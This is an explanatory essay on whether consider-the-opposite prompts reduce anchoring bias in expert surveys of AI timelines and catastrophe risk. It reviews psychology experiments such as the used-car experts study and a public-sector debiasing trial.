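# Consider-the-opposite prompts in expert forecasts of AI timelines and risk

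## What is anchoring, and what are AI experts being asked?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they already have in mind. Psychologists have documented it since the 1970s, in guesses about geography, house prices and the chance of nuclear war. The best-known remedy is consider-the-opposite, in which people, before giving a final estimate, list reasons why the number or their own first answer may be wrong.

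Surveys ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people and how likely those machines are to cause a catastrophe. Grace, Stewart and colleagues concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that there are no established methods for making such judgements well, so consider-the-opposite prompts seem a natural fit. But psychologists tested these prompts mostly on volunteers with no opinion on the question, and the results may not carry over to AI researchers, many of whom have thought about the subject for years and already have their own estimates.

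### The wheel of fortune

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard demonstration of anchoring in 1974, and Plous describes it in the book chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. A volunteer watches a wheel of fortune stop at 65. The researcher asks whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is greater or less than 65. The volunteer is fairly sure that it is less, and the researcher then asks for the exact percentage. Other volunteers answer the same questions after the wheel stops at 10. The median estimate was 45% in the group that saw 65 and 25% in the group that saw 10.

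Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them, adjust away from it and stop too early. Later work has complicated this explanation. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, list three points at which an anchor could affect an estimate: when a person searches memory for relevant facts, when they weigh those facts, and when they turn the resulting judgement into a figure. A remedy aimed at the wrong point will probably fail.

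Whatever its mechanism, anchoring is hard to avoid. In one experiment that Chapman and Johnson review, volunteers estimated the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States after seeing either 1215 or 1992, and these implausible anchors influenced their estimates as much as plausible ones like 1905 and 1939. In two studies, researchers warned people not to let the number influence them, but the warning had no effect. Rewards for accuracy had very little effect. In another study, most volunteers denied that the anchor had affected them when it plainly had.

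An anchor has to be the same kind of number as the estimate. Chapman and Johnson describe a study that asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and asked others about $200. Those who then estimated the average resident's contribution gave a mean of $14 after the $25 question and $36 after the $200 question. Others estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and their answers barely differed, at 24% and 29%. If AI forecasts behave the same way, a year in a headline should affect answers more when the question asks for a year than when it asks for a probability.

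Plous ran the anchoring test closest to the question of AI risk. Between January 1985 and May 1987, more than 2,000 people answered a survey on the chances of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before giving their own estimate, some judged whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% (99% in one version). A third group gave an estimate without seeing an anchor. The low anchor lowered estimates relative to that group, and the high anchor raised them. The effect did not seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how much they worried about them. But familiarity is not professional expertise, so the result doesn't settle whether specialists are anchored too.

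### Measuring the pull

The anchoring gap is the difference between the average estimate of people who saw the high anchor and the average estimate of people who saw the low one. For the wheel, using medians, it is 45 − 25 = 20 percentage points. A raw gap is hard to compare across questions, because 20 points mean one thing when the anchors lie 55 points apart and something else when they lie 25 apart. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a way to put different questions on a common footing, and from their work comes the anchoring index:

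anchoring index = (average estimate after high anchor − average estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives 20 ÷ 55 = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment* notes that values usually fall in between.

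The index depends a lot on where the researcher places the anchors. The Toronto figures give an index of 22 ÷ 175, or about 0.13, even though the high group's estimate was more than double the low group's, because the $200 anchor was far above what most people had in mind. Jacowitz and Kahneman dealt with this by first collecting estimates from a separate group who saw no anchor. They then set their two anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so the anchors were high and low but still within the range people gave unaided. The average index in their study was 0.49.

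Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, got a higher figure, 0.61, outside the laboratory. They used a mobile game in which 549 players made about 13,000 predictions of real events. One question asked for Tesla's share price the following Tuesday. Everyone saw the price from a week earlier, $334.34. Players who unlocked a second hint saw, at random, either that day's low ($326.00) or that day's high ($343.55). In 12 of the 62 questions the second hint was an invented prediction by a member of the game's team, and these hints had a stronger effect. In the rest the hints were true, which is a strength, since real forecasters mostly meet true numbers. But it also means that 0.61 is not purely a measure of error, because some movement towards a real price may be sensible.

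### Supplied anchors and held views

A supplied anchor is a number that the respondent gets from the question, the interviewer or the answer scale. The wheel's 65 is the purest kind because it carries no information. Chapman and Johnson restrict their review to uninformative numbers, because if people agree that a number is irrelevant and their answers still move towards it, nobody can defend the movement as a rational use of evidence. Informative numbers are harder to judge. Chapman and Johnson imagine someone valuing an inherited antique chair who recalls a local dealer's price for a very similar one, which is a sensible place to start.

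AI experts often bring a held view, an estimate they settled on before anyone asked. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at roughly 50% with no time horizon, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Either would presumably give a survey a similar number. Answers that cluster near a number are a sign of bias in the wheel experiment, but an expert's answer that stays near a held view is little evidence of bias. The view may sum up years of reading papers, running experiments and watching earlier predictions fail, and an expert who dropped it just because they were given a questionnaire would be a worse forecaster.

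A view someone already holds can still mislead them as an anchor does. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Their median estimates were 2,250 and 512 respectively; the correct answer is 40,320. The students were given no anchor but seem to have made their own by multiplying the first few numbers, then giving that partial result too much weight, though it was real information about the answer. An AI researcher who formed a timeline in 2022 and has changed it only slightly since may be making the same mistake, or may have correctly judged that the news justified only a small change.

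It is difficult to tell from the outside whether a forecaster is anchored or has a considered opinion that has held up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 people gave in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 of how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Of these people, 74% ended up within one level of their earlier forecast, which could reflect either explanation. One level is a generous margin, given that the experts' average moved only from 7.86 to 8.06. The anchoring index can't distinguish the two explanations, because it requires a researcher to give people different anchors at random, and researchers can't assign careers at random.

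### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance each is well calibrated on those ten if seven of them happen.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each of the seven events that happened and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each of the three that did not, for an average of 0.21. A colleague who said 90% for all ten would score 0.01 seven times and 0.81 three times, for an average of 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time.

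Both measures need outcomes, preferably many, and AI forecasting has few. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The problem is worst for the questions people care about most. If an expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100, nobody will be able to score the answer in time to learn from it.

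### The questions and who asks them

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Questions about them usually fix either the probability or the year and ask for the other. Grace and colleagues used both forms in their survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, typically 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms produce different dates, which is one reason for using both. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers to show how the probability rises over time, then averaged the curves.

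The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In autumn 2023, the experts' averaged forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) first asks panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, under a definition that covers nearly all non-physical professional work and caps the cost. It then asks in which year they would expect that to happen, assuming it does. In spring 2026, the experts'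 median answers were 80% and 2050. Because the 2050 median assumes the event happens, it is not directly comparable with the 2047 figure from the survey of authors.

Catastrophe questions vary even more. Grace and colleagues asked, in one of several versions, how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with an audience at Harvard, the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and makes its question conditional on the pace of AI progress up to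 2030. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with rewards for accurate predictions and persuasive written reasons. Anyone can join the yearly survey in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and some of its questions resolve within months. Its respondents' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, far earlier than either expert group's, though people who volunteer for such a survey are probably not typical.

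Several of these exercises include company staff. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities about AI that does AI research. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

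METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if models reached certain hypothetical results, to help its staff interpret real ones. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and to decide in advance what signs would make them revise their plans. They advise against planning around any single date. Under that approach, a moderate error in the median does limited damage. But if many experts rely on the same few numbers, the range of their answers will be too narrow, and planners may leave out a scenario they needed.

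Most AI researchers and company staff worked out their estimates long before the survey. It is unclear whether listing reasons against those estimates would improve their calibration, because no published experiment appears to have given consider-the-opposite prompts to AI experts and then scored their forecasts.

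## How does considering the opposite weaken an anchor?

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) argue in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that an anchor changes which facts people have in mind when they make an estimate, a process they call selective accessibility. If so, a consider-the-opposite prompt should weaken the anchor's effect by asking people for the facts they have overlooked, even though warnings and rewards do not weaken it.

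### From anchor to estimate

Anchoring starts when people compare the true figure with the anchor, before they estimate the figure. In one of Strack and Mussweiler's examples, someone who doesn't know the length of the Mississippi can't compare it directly with 3,000 miles, so they consider whether the river could be that long, perhaps by picturing the United States from north to south. If the anchor is 200 miles, picturing Louisiana is enough.

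People usually test a possible answer by looking for facts that fit it. Those facts are then fresh in memory when people make their own estimate, which they base mostly on whatever comes to mind easily. The facts may all be true, but they are a lopsided sample, so the estimate leans towards the anchor.

People also have facts in memory that don't fit the anchor, and asking them why the anchor may be wrong brings those facts to mind in time for the estimate. This would also explain why warnings fail. Someone warned that a number may have biased them still has to guess how far it moved them and correct by that amount. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer point out in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that listing contrary reasons doesn't require that guess.

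*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes two experiments that tried to observe which facts come to mind after people see an anchor. In one, people judged whether Germany's average annual temperature was above or below either 5°C or 20°C, then did a timed word-recognition task. Those who had seen 5°C recognised "cold" and "snow" faster, and those who had seen 20°C recognised "hot" and "sun" faster. In the other, people listed their thoughts as they considered the length of the river Elbe. These thoughts tended to imply a long river after a high anchor and a short one after a low anchor.

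An anchor seems to work by bringing relevant facts to mind, not just by leaving a number in people's heads. Strack and Mussweiler tested this on 32 students at the University of Würzburg. Some judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. They then estimated either its height or its width. Other students answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions were about the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the second question switched dimension. If the number had simply stuck, it would have had about as much effect in both cases, whereas facts about a building's height don't help much in judging its width.

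Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, ran larger tests online. In one, people compared New York City's average annual temperature with 102°F and then estimated its average winter or summer temperature. Their winter estimates averaged 35.1°F, against 29.5°F among people who saw no anchor, but their summer estimates did not rise. An anchor of −4°F lowered summer estimates and did not change winter ones. Bahník and Strack argue that anyone estimating a summer temperature already thinks of hot days, so an anchor that brings hot days to mind adds nothing.

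A consider-the-opposite prompt should weaken an anchor only if it brings to mind reasons the forecaster has not already weighed. An AI researcher who has spent years arguing with colleagues about timelines may have few such reasons left to consider.

Strack and Mussweiler also expected no anchoring in people who know the answer. Someone who knows that the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long will presumably say so whatever the anchor. Nobody had tested this when they wrote. No AI expert knows when AI will outperform people, but an expert with a settled estimate might retrieve it from memory instead of building a new one. In that case, an anchor would have little effect.

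One of the studies behind selective accessibility, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, failed to replicate in 2019, so direct tests of the prompt matter more than the theory.

### Reasons for and against

During the 1996 American presidential primaries, Chapman and Johnson asked 234 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to write down the last two digits of their social security number and treat them as a probability. The students compared this number with the chance that a Republican would win the election. Some then wrote one reason why a Republican would win, others wrote one reason why a Republican would not, and the rest gave no reason. Finally, they all estimated the chance of a Republican win.

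Chapman and Johnson sorted the reasons by whether they fitted the anchor. A reason why a Republican would win supports an anchor above 50% and contradicts one below 50%. Because the digits ran from 0 to 99 instead of taking one high and one low value, they measured anchoring as the number of points the estimate rose for each one-point rise in the anchor. This slope can be interpreted much like the anchoring index. It was 0.31 for students who gave no reason, 0.27 for those who gave a supporting reason and 0.11 for those who gave a contrary one. The last slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

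Contrary reasons reduced the anchor's effect by about two thirds, while supporting reasons made no real difference. We would expect this under selective accessibility, because people who have just seen a high number are already thinking of reasons for a high number. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the same asymmetry in 1980 when they asked people for reasons for and against their own answers to quiz questions.

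The result also counts against the idea that people treat the request as a hint. If students who had to argue against a number took the request as a sign that the experimenter thought it was wrong, then students who had to argue for it should have concluded that it was right and moved closer to it, which didn't happen. Over half the students thought the experimenters wanted the number to influence them, and the prompt worked much the same on them as on the others.

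I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

The sorting at 50% was crude. A student whose digits were 52 and who explained why a Republican would lose counted as contradicting the anchor, though the two barely conflict. Chapman and Johnson also left out 44 of the 234 students, mostly for not following the instructions. Some of the 44 had written that they knew nothing about politics, so the result describes people who could think of a reason.

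Chapman and Johnson found a similar pattern in 1993 when they asked about the chance that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia for military action within a year. The anchors were 30% and 70%. Without reasons, the average estimates were 29.5% after the low anchor and 53.5% after the high one, an anchoring index of 0.60. With a contrary reason, they were 35.3% and 41.5%, an index of 0.15. Supporting reasons gave an index of 0.43, which was not reliably different from the index without reasons.

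Another experiment measured where people directed their attention. Twenty-four students said how much rent they would pay for an apartment shown next to a much better or much worse one, which served as the anchor. Distance, appearance and safety were described in on-screen boxes that opened only while the mouse was over them, so the computer could time how long each student looked. Without a prompt, students looked longer at the apartment's best feature when the anchor was good and at its worst feature when the anchor was bad. Students who first had to name the feature on which the two apartments differed most showed the opposite pattern, and the anchor had no reliable effect on the rent they said they would pay. They did not look at more information overall, so the prompt seems to have redirected their attention without increasing it.

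The last experiment in the series suggests that knowledge may not protect against anchors. Before seeing any anchor, some students listed things they did that improved or threatened their health, and others did the same for their risk of being a victim of crime. Those who had listed health items were then more strongly anchored on a question about deaths from heart disease and cancer. The effect for crime was in the same direction but too small to be reliable. Chapman and Johnson suggest that anchors have a larger effect when people have more reasons in mind to select from, as long as they still have to construct the answer. They distinguish this from real expertise, which also makes the knowledge more accurate. AI forecasters have many reasons in mind but very little feedback on which of them are good, so it is unclear how closely they resemble real experts.

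### Sixty car experts

Students guessing about elections know little and have nothing at stake, so Mussweiler and colleagues tested whether the prompt would work on people who make judgements professionally. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and dealerships and spoke to 60 men (44 mechanics and 16 dealers), all with more than five years in the trade. He said that his girlfriend had dented the car and that he wasn't sure it was worth repairing. He gave each expert the car's mileage and year and let him inspect it.

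The experimenter then told half of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the other half about 5,000. An independent expert had put the price at 3,300 marks for someone selling to a dealer and 4,500 for someone buying from one, so each anchor was 500 marks outside that range. The experimenter asked whether his figure was too high or too low. He also told half of the experts in each group that a friend had called the figure too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and asked them for arguments against the figure. Finally, he asked all the experts for their own valuations. Each of the four resulting groups had 15 experts.

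| | Average after 2,800 marks | Average after 5,000 marks | Anchoring gap | Anchoring index | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 | 3,042 |
| Reasons against the anchor | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 | 2,957 |

Experts who gave no reasons were anchored about as strongly as the average volunteer in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, even though the experts had the car in front of them. Listing reasons removed two thirds of the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups. The low-anchor group moved up by 263 marks and the high-anchor group moved down by 433, so the midpoint between them fell by only 85 marks.

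These figures are rough because each cell had 15 people. The test statistics that Mussweiler and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 240 marks for the difference between any two groups. The gap shrank by 696 marks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 1,370 marks. The data are therefore consistent with both a prompt that does almost nothing and one that removes the anchor completely.

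Small studies that reach statistical significance also tend to overstate effects. In *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025) estimate that anchoring experiments rarely have more than a 30% chance of detecting the effect they test for. They repeated one study with a much larger sample, and the anchor raised people's bids by 3.4%, compared with 31% in the original. Their paper is about anchoring rather than the consider-the-opposite technique, but the evidence for the technique also comes from small samples. In favour of the technique, the car experts' drop from 0.47 to 0.16 is close to what Chapman and Johnson found with the question about troops.

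The experts found it harder to argue against the low anchor, giving an average of 1.33 reasons why 2,800 marks was too low and 2.67 reasons why 5,000 was too high. Mussweiler and colleagues think this is because 2,800 was near what a dealer would actually pay, so the experts found it reasonable. The average valuation across all 60 experts was 2,999 marks. An AI researcher's own estimate is also a number the researcher already finds reasonable, so objections to it may be just as hard to find.

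Politeness could also explain the result. A mechanic who hears a customer say that his car should fetch 5,000 marks may be reluctant to disappoint him. Asking for objections gives the mechanic permission to be frank, so the prompt might change what he says without changing what he thinks. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that politeness can't explain why valuations also moved in the low-anchor group, since few customers mind hearing that their car is worth more than they thought. The argument is sound, but those valuations moved by only 263 marks, about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

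Their other reply is that experts in the high-anchor group who listed more objections gave lower valuations, with a correlation of −0.39. Politeness would not explain this, because every expert had the same permission to be frank. But the correlation is based on 15 men and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and there was no such relationship in the low-anchor group. Neither reply addresses the possibility that the friend's opinion of the price, which the experts had heard just before giving reasons, moved their valuations by itself.

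### Shrinking the gap and moving the centre

Mussweiler and colleagues ran a second experiment partly to settle the politeness question. They told 31 Würzburg students that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked the anchors, so disagreeing with one would offend nobody. The students judged the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would get the nomination to stand. Each student saw an anchor of 20% on one question and 80% on the other. After comparing the chance with the anchor, one group listed three reasons why the event would happen, another listed three reasons why it would not, and a third listed none.

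In the car experiment, the reasons always went against the anchor. Here Mussweiler and colleagues varied the anchor and the direction of the reasons separately, so some students gave reasons that supported their anchor. To pool the two questions, they expressed each answer as the number of standard deviations from that question's average.

| Reasons listed | Average after 20% | Average after 80% | Anchoring gap | Midpoint |
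|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | −0.01 |
| Three why it would happen | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Three why it would not | −0.67 | −0.26 | 0.41 | −0.46 |

The reasons moved every estimate in the direction they supported by about half a standard deviation, whichever anchor the student had seen. The anchoring gap did not shrink significantly. With ten or eleven students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction. The gap's fall from 0.76 to 0.41 among students who argued against the event may be a real reduction, but there was no sign of one among those who argued for it.

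This suggests a different reading of the car experts' results. Among the Würzburg students who, like the car experts, argued against their anchor, those who saw 80% and listed reasons against the event averaged −0.26, and those who saw 20% and listed reasons for it averaged 0.12. The high-anchor students ended up below the low-anchor students, so their reasons more than cancelled the anchor's effect.

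The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups can close in two ways. The prompt may restore the missing facts, so that both groups end up near where they would have been without an anchor. Or it may just push each group in the direction of the reasons it has to give. The experimenter asks the high group for reasons to go lower and the low group for reasons to go higher, so their estimates move toward each other. In both cases the gap shrinks and the midpoint stays about where it was. The car experiment can't distinguish between the two because every expert heard an anchor before valuing the car.

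Chapman and Johnson's figures on sending troops to Yugoslavia allow a rough comparison between giving everybody the same prompt and asking each person to argue against their own anchor. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates was 24 points among students who gave no reasons, 12.7 points when all gave reasons against sending troops, and 6.2 points when each argued against their own anchor. Giving reasons against sending troops also lowered the midpoint of the two groups' estimates from 41.5% to about 35%. Reasons in favour roughly halved the gap too, but left the midpoint almost unchanged, so the results are less neat than the Würzburg pattern.

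Experts who answer surveys about AI already hold different views, and nobody has assigned them anchors. If a survey asks them all why AI might take longer than they expect, their average forecast date will probably move later, whether or not it was too early. If it asks why AI might be more dangerous than they think, their probabilities of catastrophe will probably rise. Researchers could easily mistake either shift for the correction of a bias.

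Mussweiler and colleagues warn in a note at the end of their article that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement if people correct for an influence that does not exist. The risk is small in an experiment, where the researcher has planted the anchor, but larger for an expert whose estimate reflects good evidence.

The case for the prompt is strongest when people know which way the anchor is pulling them. In negotiations, a buyer can assume that the seller's opening price is high. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, found that whoever made the first offer usually got the better deal, but that this advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that contradicted the offer, such as the opponent's walk-away price. *Choosing not to get anchored* reports that thinking of more counteroffers also reduces anchoring, at least when people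 know which way to adjust. The case for using the prompt on AI timelines is weaker because nobody knows whether a forecast of, say, 2035 for human-level AI is too early or too late.

Asking for reasons in both directions might avoid this problem. The upward and downward pushes in Würzburg were nearly equal, so they might cancel out and leave only the benefit of wider thinking. But none of these experiments had people list reasons on both sides after seeing an anchor. The closest is Chapman and Johnson's health experiment, where students listed both good and bad habits before seeing the anchor, and the anchor then had a stronger effect.

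The number of reasons matters too. Chapman and Johnson asked for one reason, and the car experts gave as many as they liked. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) shows that asking for a longer list can backfire. The study was about hindsight bias, people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to think they would have predicted it. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who weren't told who won gave the side they were judging a 48% chance of winning. Those who were told, and were asked what chance they would have given the winner beforehand, said 58%.

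Listing two ways the war could have gone differently brought this down to 54%, which was not a reliable improvement. Listing ten raised it to 68%. The students found the long list much harder and managed about nine on average. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. The study tested hindsight rather than forecasting, but a researcher who is almost certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2030, and who struggles to list ten reasons why it won't, could end up more certain.

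## How much of an anchor is left, and do other remedies do better?

In 2000, Mussweiler and colleagues described consider-the-opposite as apparently the first method to reduce anchoring. A much larger experiment has since confirmed that it works, but the technique removed just under a third of the anchoring gap on one question and just under half on another. It is probably still the most reliable short remedy, partly because the obvious alternatives, warnings and rewards, do almost nothing. A few other remedies may work better, but they take much longer or have less evidence.

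### Two reasons why the number is wrong

For *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues ran the larger experiment online with 1,221 British public-sector workers, nearly a third of them managers. They recruited the workers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and took their two scenarios from earlier Italian research.

In one scenario, participants imagined running a town's public relations office and setting the maximum number of working days staff could take to answer a citizen's email. They first considered whether the limit should be higher or lower than either 2 or 90 days, depending on their group. In the other scenario, they rated the performance, out of 100, of an employee who had met most of her goals, got on well with colleagues and shown moderate creativity. Participants read that they had given her either 51 or 91 the year before, and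 considered whether this year's rating should be higher or lower.

Half of the participants then gave their answer. The other half first typed two reasons why the number might be wrong. People who had seen 2 days had to explain why that might be too short, and people who had seen 90 had to explain why that might be too long.

| | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Anchoring gap | Anchoring index |
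|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply time, no reasons | 3.7 days | 23.7 days | 20.0 | 0.23 |
| Reply time, two reasons | 5.2 days | 19.0 days | 13.8 | 0.16 |
| Rating, no reasons | 69.7 points | 88.2 points | 18.6 | 0.46 |
| Rating, two reasons | 71.7 points | 81.6 points | 9.8 | 0.25 |

The prompt moved all four averages away from the anchor by a statistically significant amount. Nagtegaal and colleagues measured the shifts with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For reply times, d was 0.43 after the low anchor and 0.26 after the high one. For ratings, it was 0.23 after the low anchor and 0.76 after the high one.

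The anchors still had a very strong effect after participants argued against them. The low-anchor and high-anchor groups differed by 1.37 standard deviations on reply times and 1.96 on ratings when participants gave no reasons against the anchor, and by about 1.2 on both when they did. Even that reduced effect is larger than the average of 0.825 reported in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), perhaps because the scenarios gave participants so little else to go on.

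The rating scenario is closer than most anchoring experiments to testing a view someone already holds, because participants were told the anchor was their own earlier judgement. But they had only just read it, whereas a real manager who gave someone 91 would remember why. Last year's rating is also evidence about this year's performance, so staying near it is partly sensible. Neither scenario has a correct answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people's answers improved when the gap shrank.

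It also has the same ambiguity as the car study. The prompt told each group which way to argue, and the groups moved towards each other. The high-anchor groups moved further than the low-anchor groups, so the midpoint fell from 13.7 to 12.1 days and from 79.0 to 76.6 points. No group answered before seeing an anchor, so we can't tell which midpoint was closer to what people would have said unaided. Nagtegaal and colleagues also mention that writing reasons down might make people feel accountable for their answer. That could change the answer whatever the reasons are.

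Nagtegaal and colleagues also compared managers with other employees, though they had not predicted any difference. The prompt hardly helped the managers on reply times, where their gap fell from 15.4 days to 13.3, while the employees' gap fell from 22.0 to 14.1. It helped the managers more on ratings, cutting their gap from 20.8 points to 8.8, compared with 17.5 to 10.4 for the employees. The researchers suggest that managers may know the relevant rules better; most British public bodies have 20 days to answer a freedom-of-information request. Only about 90 managers saw each version, so I wouldn't read much into the pattern.

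### The share of the gap that remains

The table below shows how much of the anchoring gap remained in each experiment where people argued against their own anchor. The two older student experiments are Chapman and Johnson's. The figures for the election question are slopes, not gaps.

| Question | People | Without reasons | With reasons | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending troops to Yugoslavia | Students | 24.0 points | 6.2 points | 26% |
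| Value of a used car | 60 car experts | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 33% |
| Chance of a Republican win | 190 students | 0.31 | 0.11 | 35% |
| Employee's rating | 1,205 public-sector workers | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 53% |
| Email reply time | 1,204 public-sector workers | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 69% |

Between a quarter and about a third of the gap remained in the older, smaller experiments, compared with more than half in the large recent one. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects when they find any, so the lower figures are probably too optimistic. The averages and standard deviations that Nagtegaal and colleagues report imply that roughly 45% to 62% of the gap remained for the ratings and 58% to 82% for the reply times (95% confidence intervals). The interval for the car experts runs from none of the gap to nearly all of it, so their result does not contradict the others.

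The setting may also matter. The car experts were talking to a customer in person, whereas the public-sector workers were typing into a web form for a small payment, and some probably gave the first two reasons that came to mind. A survey of AI researchers would be more like the web form. If it included a short written prompt, I would expect half to two thirds of an anchor's effect to remain.

### Fifty years of studies

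*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* brings together 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.765 to 0.884. The researchers found extensive publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, but the average stayed large after they corrected for it. The results vary enormously, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular question.

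Anchoring was weaker in studies that used some kind of debiasing or paid people for accuracy, but those studies may also have differed in other ways. The same team therefore varied the conditions themselves in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, described in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*.

Debiasing also reduced anchoring in the new experiment, but incentives had little or no effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that combined the two projects, reports the same results. The apparent benefit of incentives in the published studies may therefore come from something else about those studies. The evidence for debiasing is stronger because it reduced anchoring in both the published studies and the new experiment. However, "debiasing" could mean anything from a sentence of advice to a training course, so this is better evidence that people can reduce anchoring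 than that any particular prompt reduces it.

### Does it work for the reason its inventors gave?

The metastudy counts against selective accessibility, the theory that led Mussweiler and colleagues to try the prompt. The results fit better with Tversky and Kahneman's older theory that people adjust too little from the anchor, or with explanations based on random error in people's estimates.

The abstract doesn't explain why, but two of its findings fit the theory poorly. One is that anchoring was stronger under cognitive load, when people had to do a second mental task at the same time. If people adjust step by step from the anchor, a distraction should make them stop sooner and end up closer to it. If the anchor instead works by bringing matching facts to mind, distracted people should presumably recall fewer of them, so there is no obvious reason for a stronger effect.

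More extreme anchors also had larger effects. Mussweiler and colleagues had written that extremity makes no difference, citing an experiment in which people's estimates of Gandhi's age moved towards an anchor of 140 years. Someone asked whether Gandhi lived to 140 probably thinks of the same facts as someone asked about 100, so selective accessibility doesn't explain why the effect would keep growing. The adjustment theory does, because a more distant anchor requires a larger adjustment.

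Selective accessibility already had other problems. It implies that comparing something with a high number makes high examples come to mind more easily. Bahník tested this in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* by asking people for an example after the comparison, and found no such effect. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) treats selective accessibility as already disproved.

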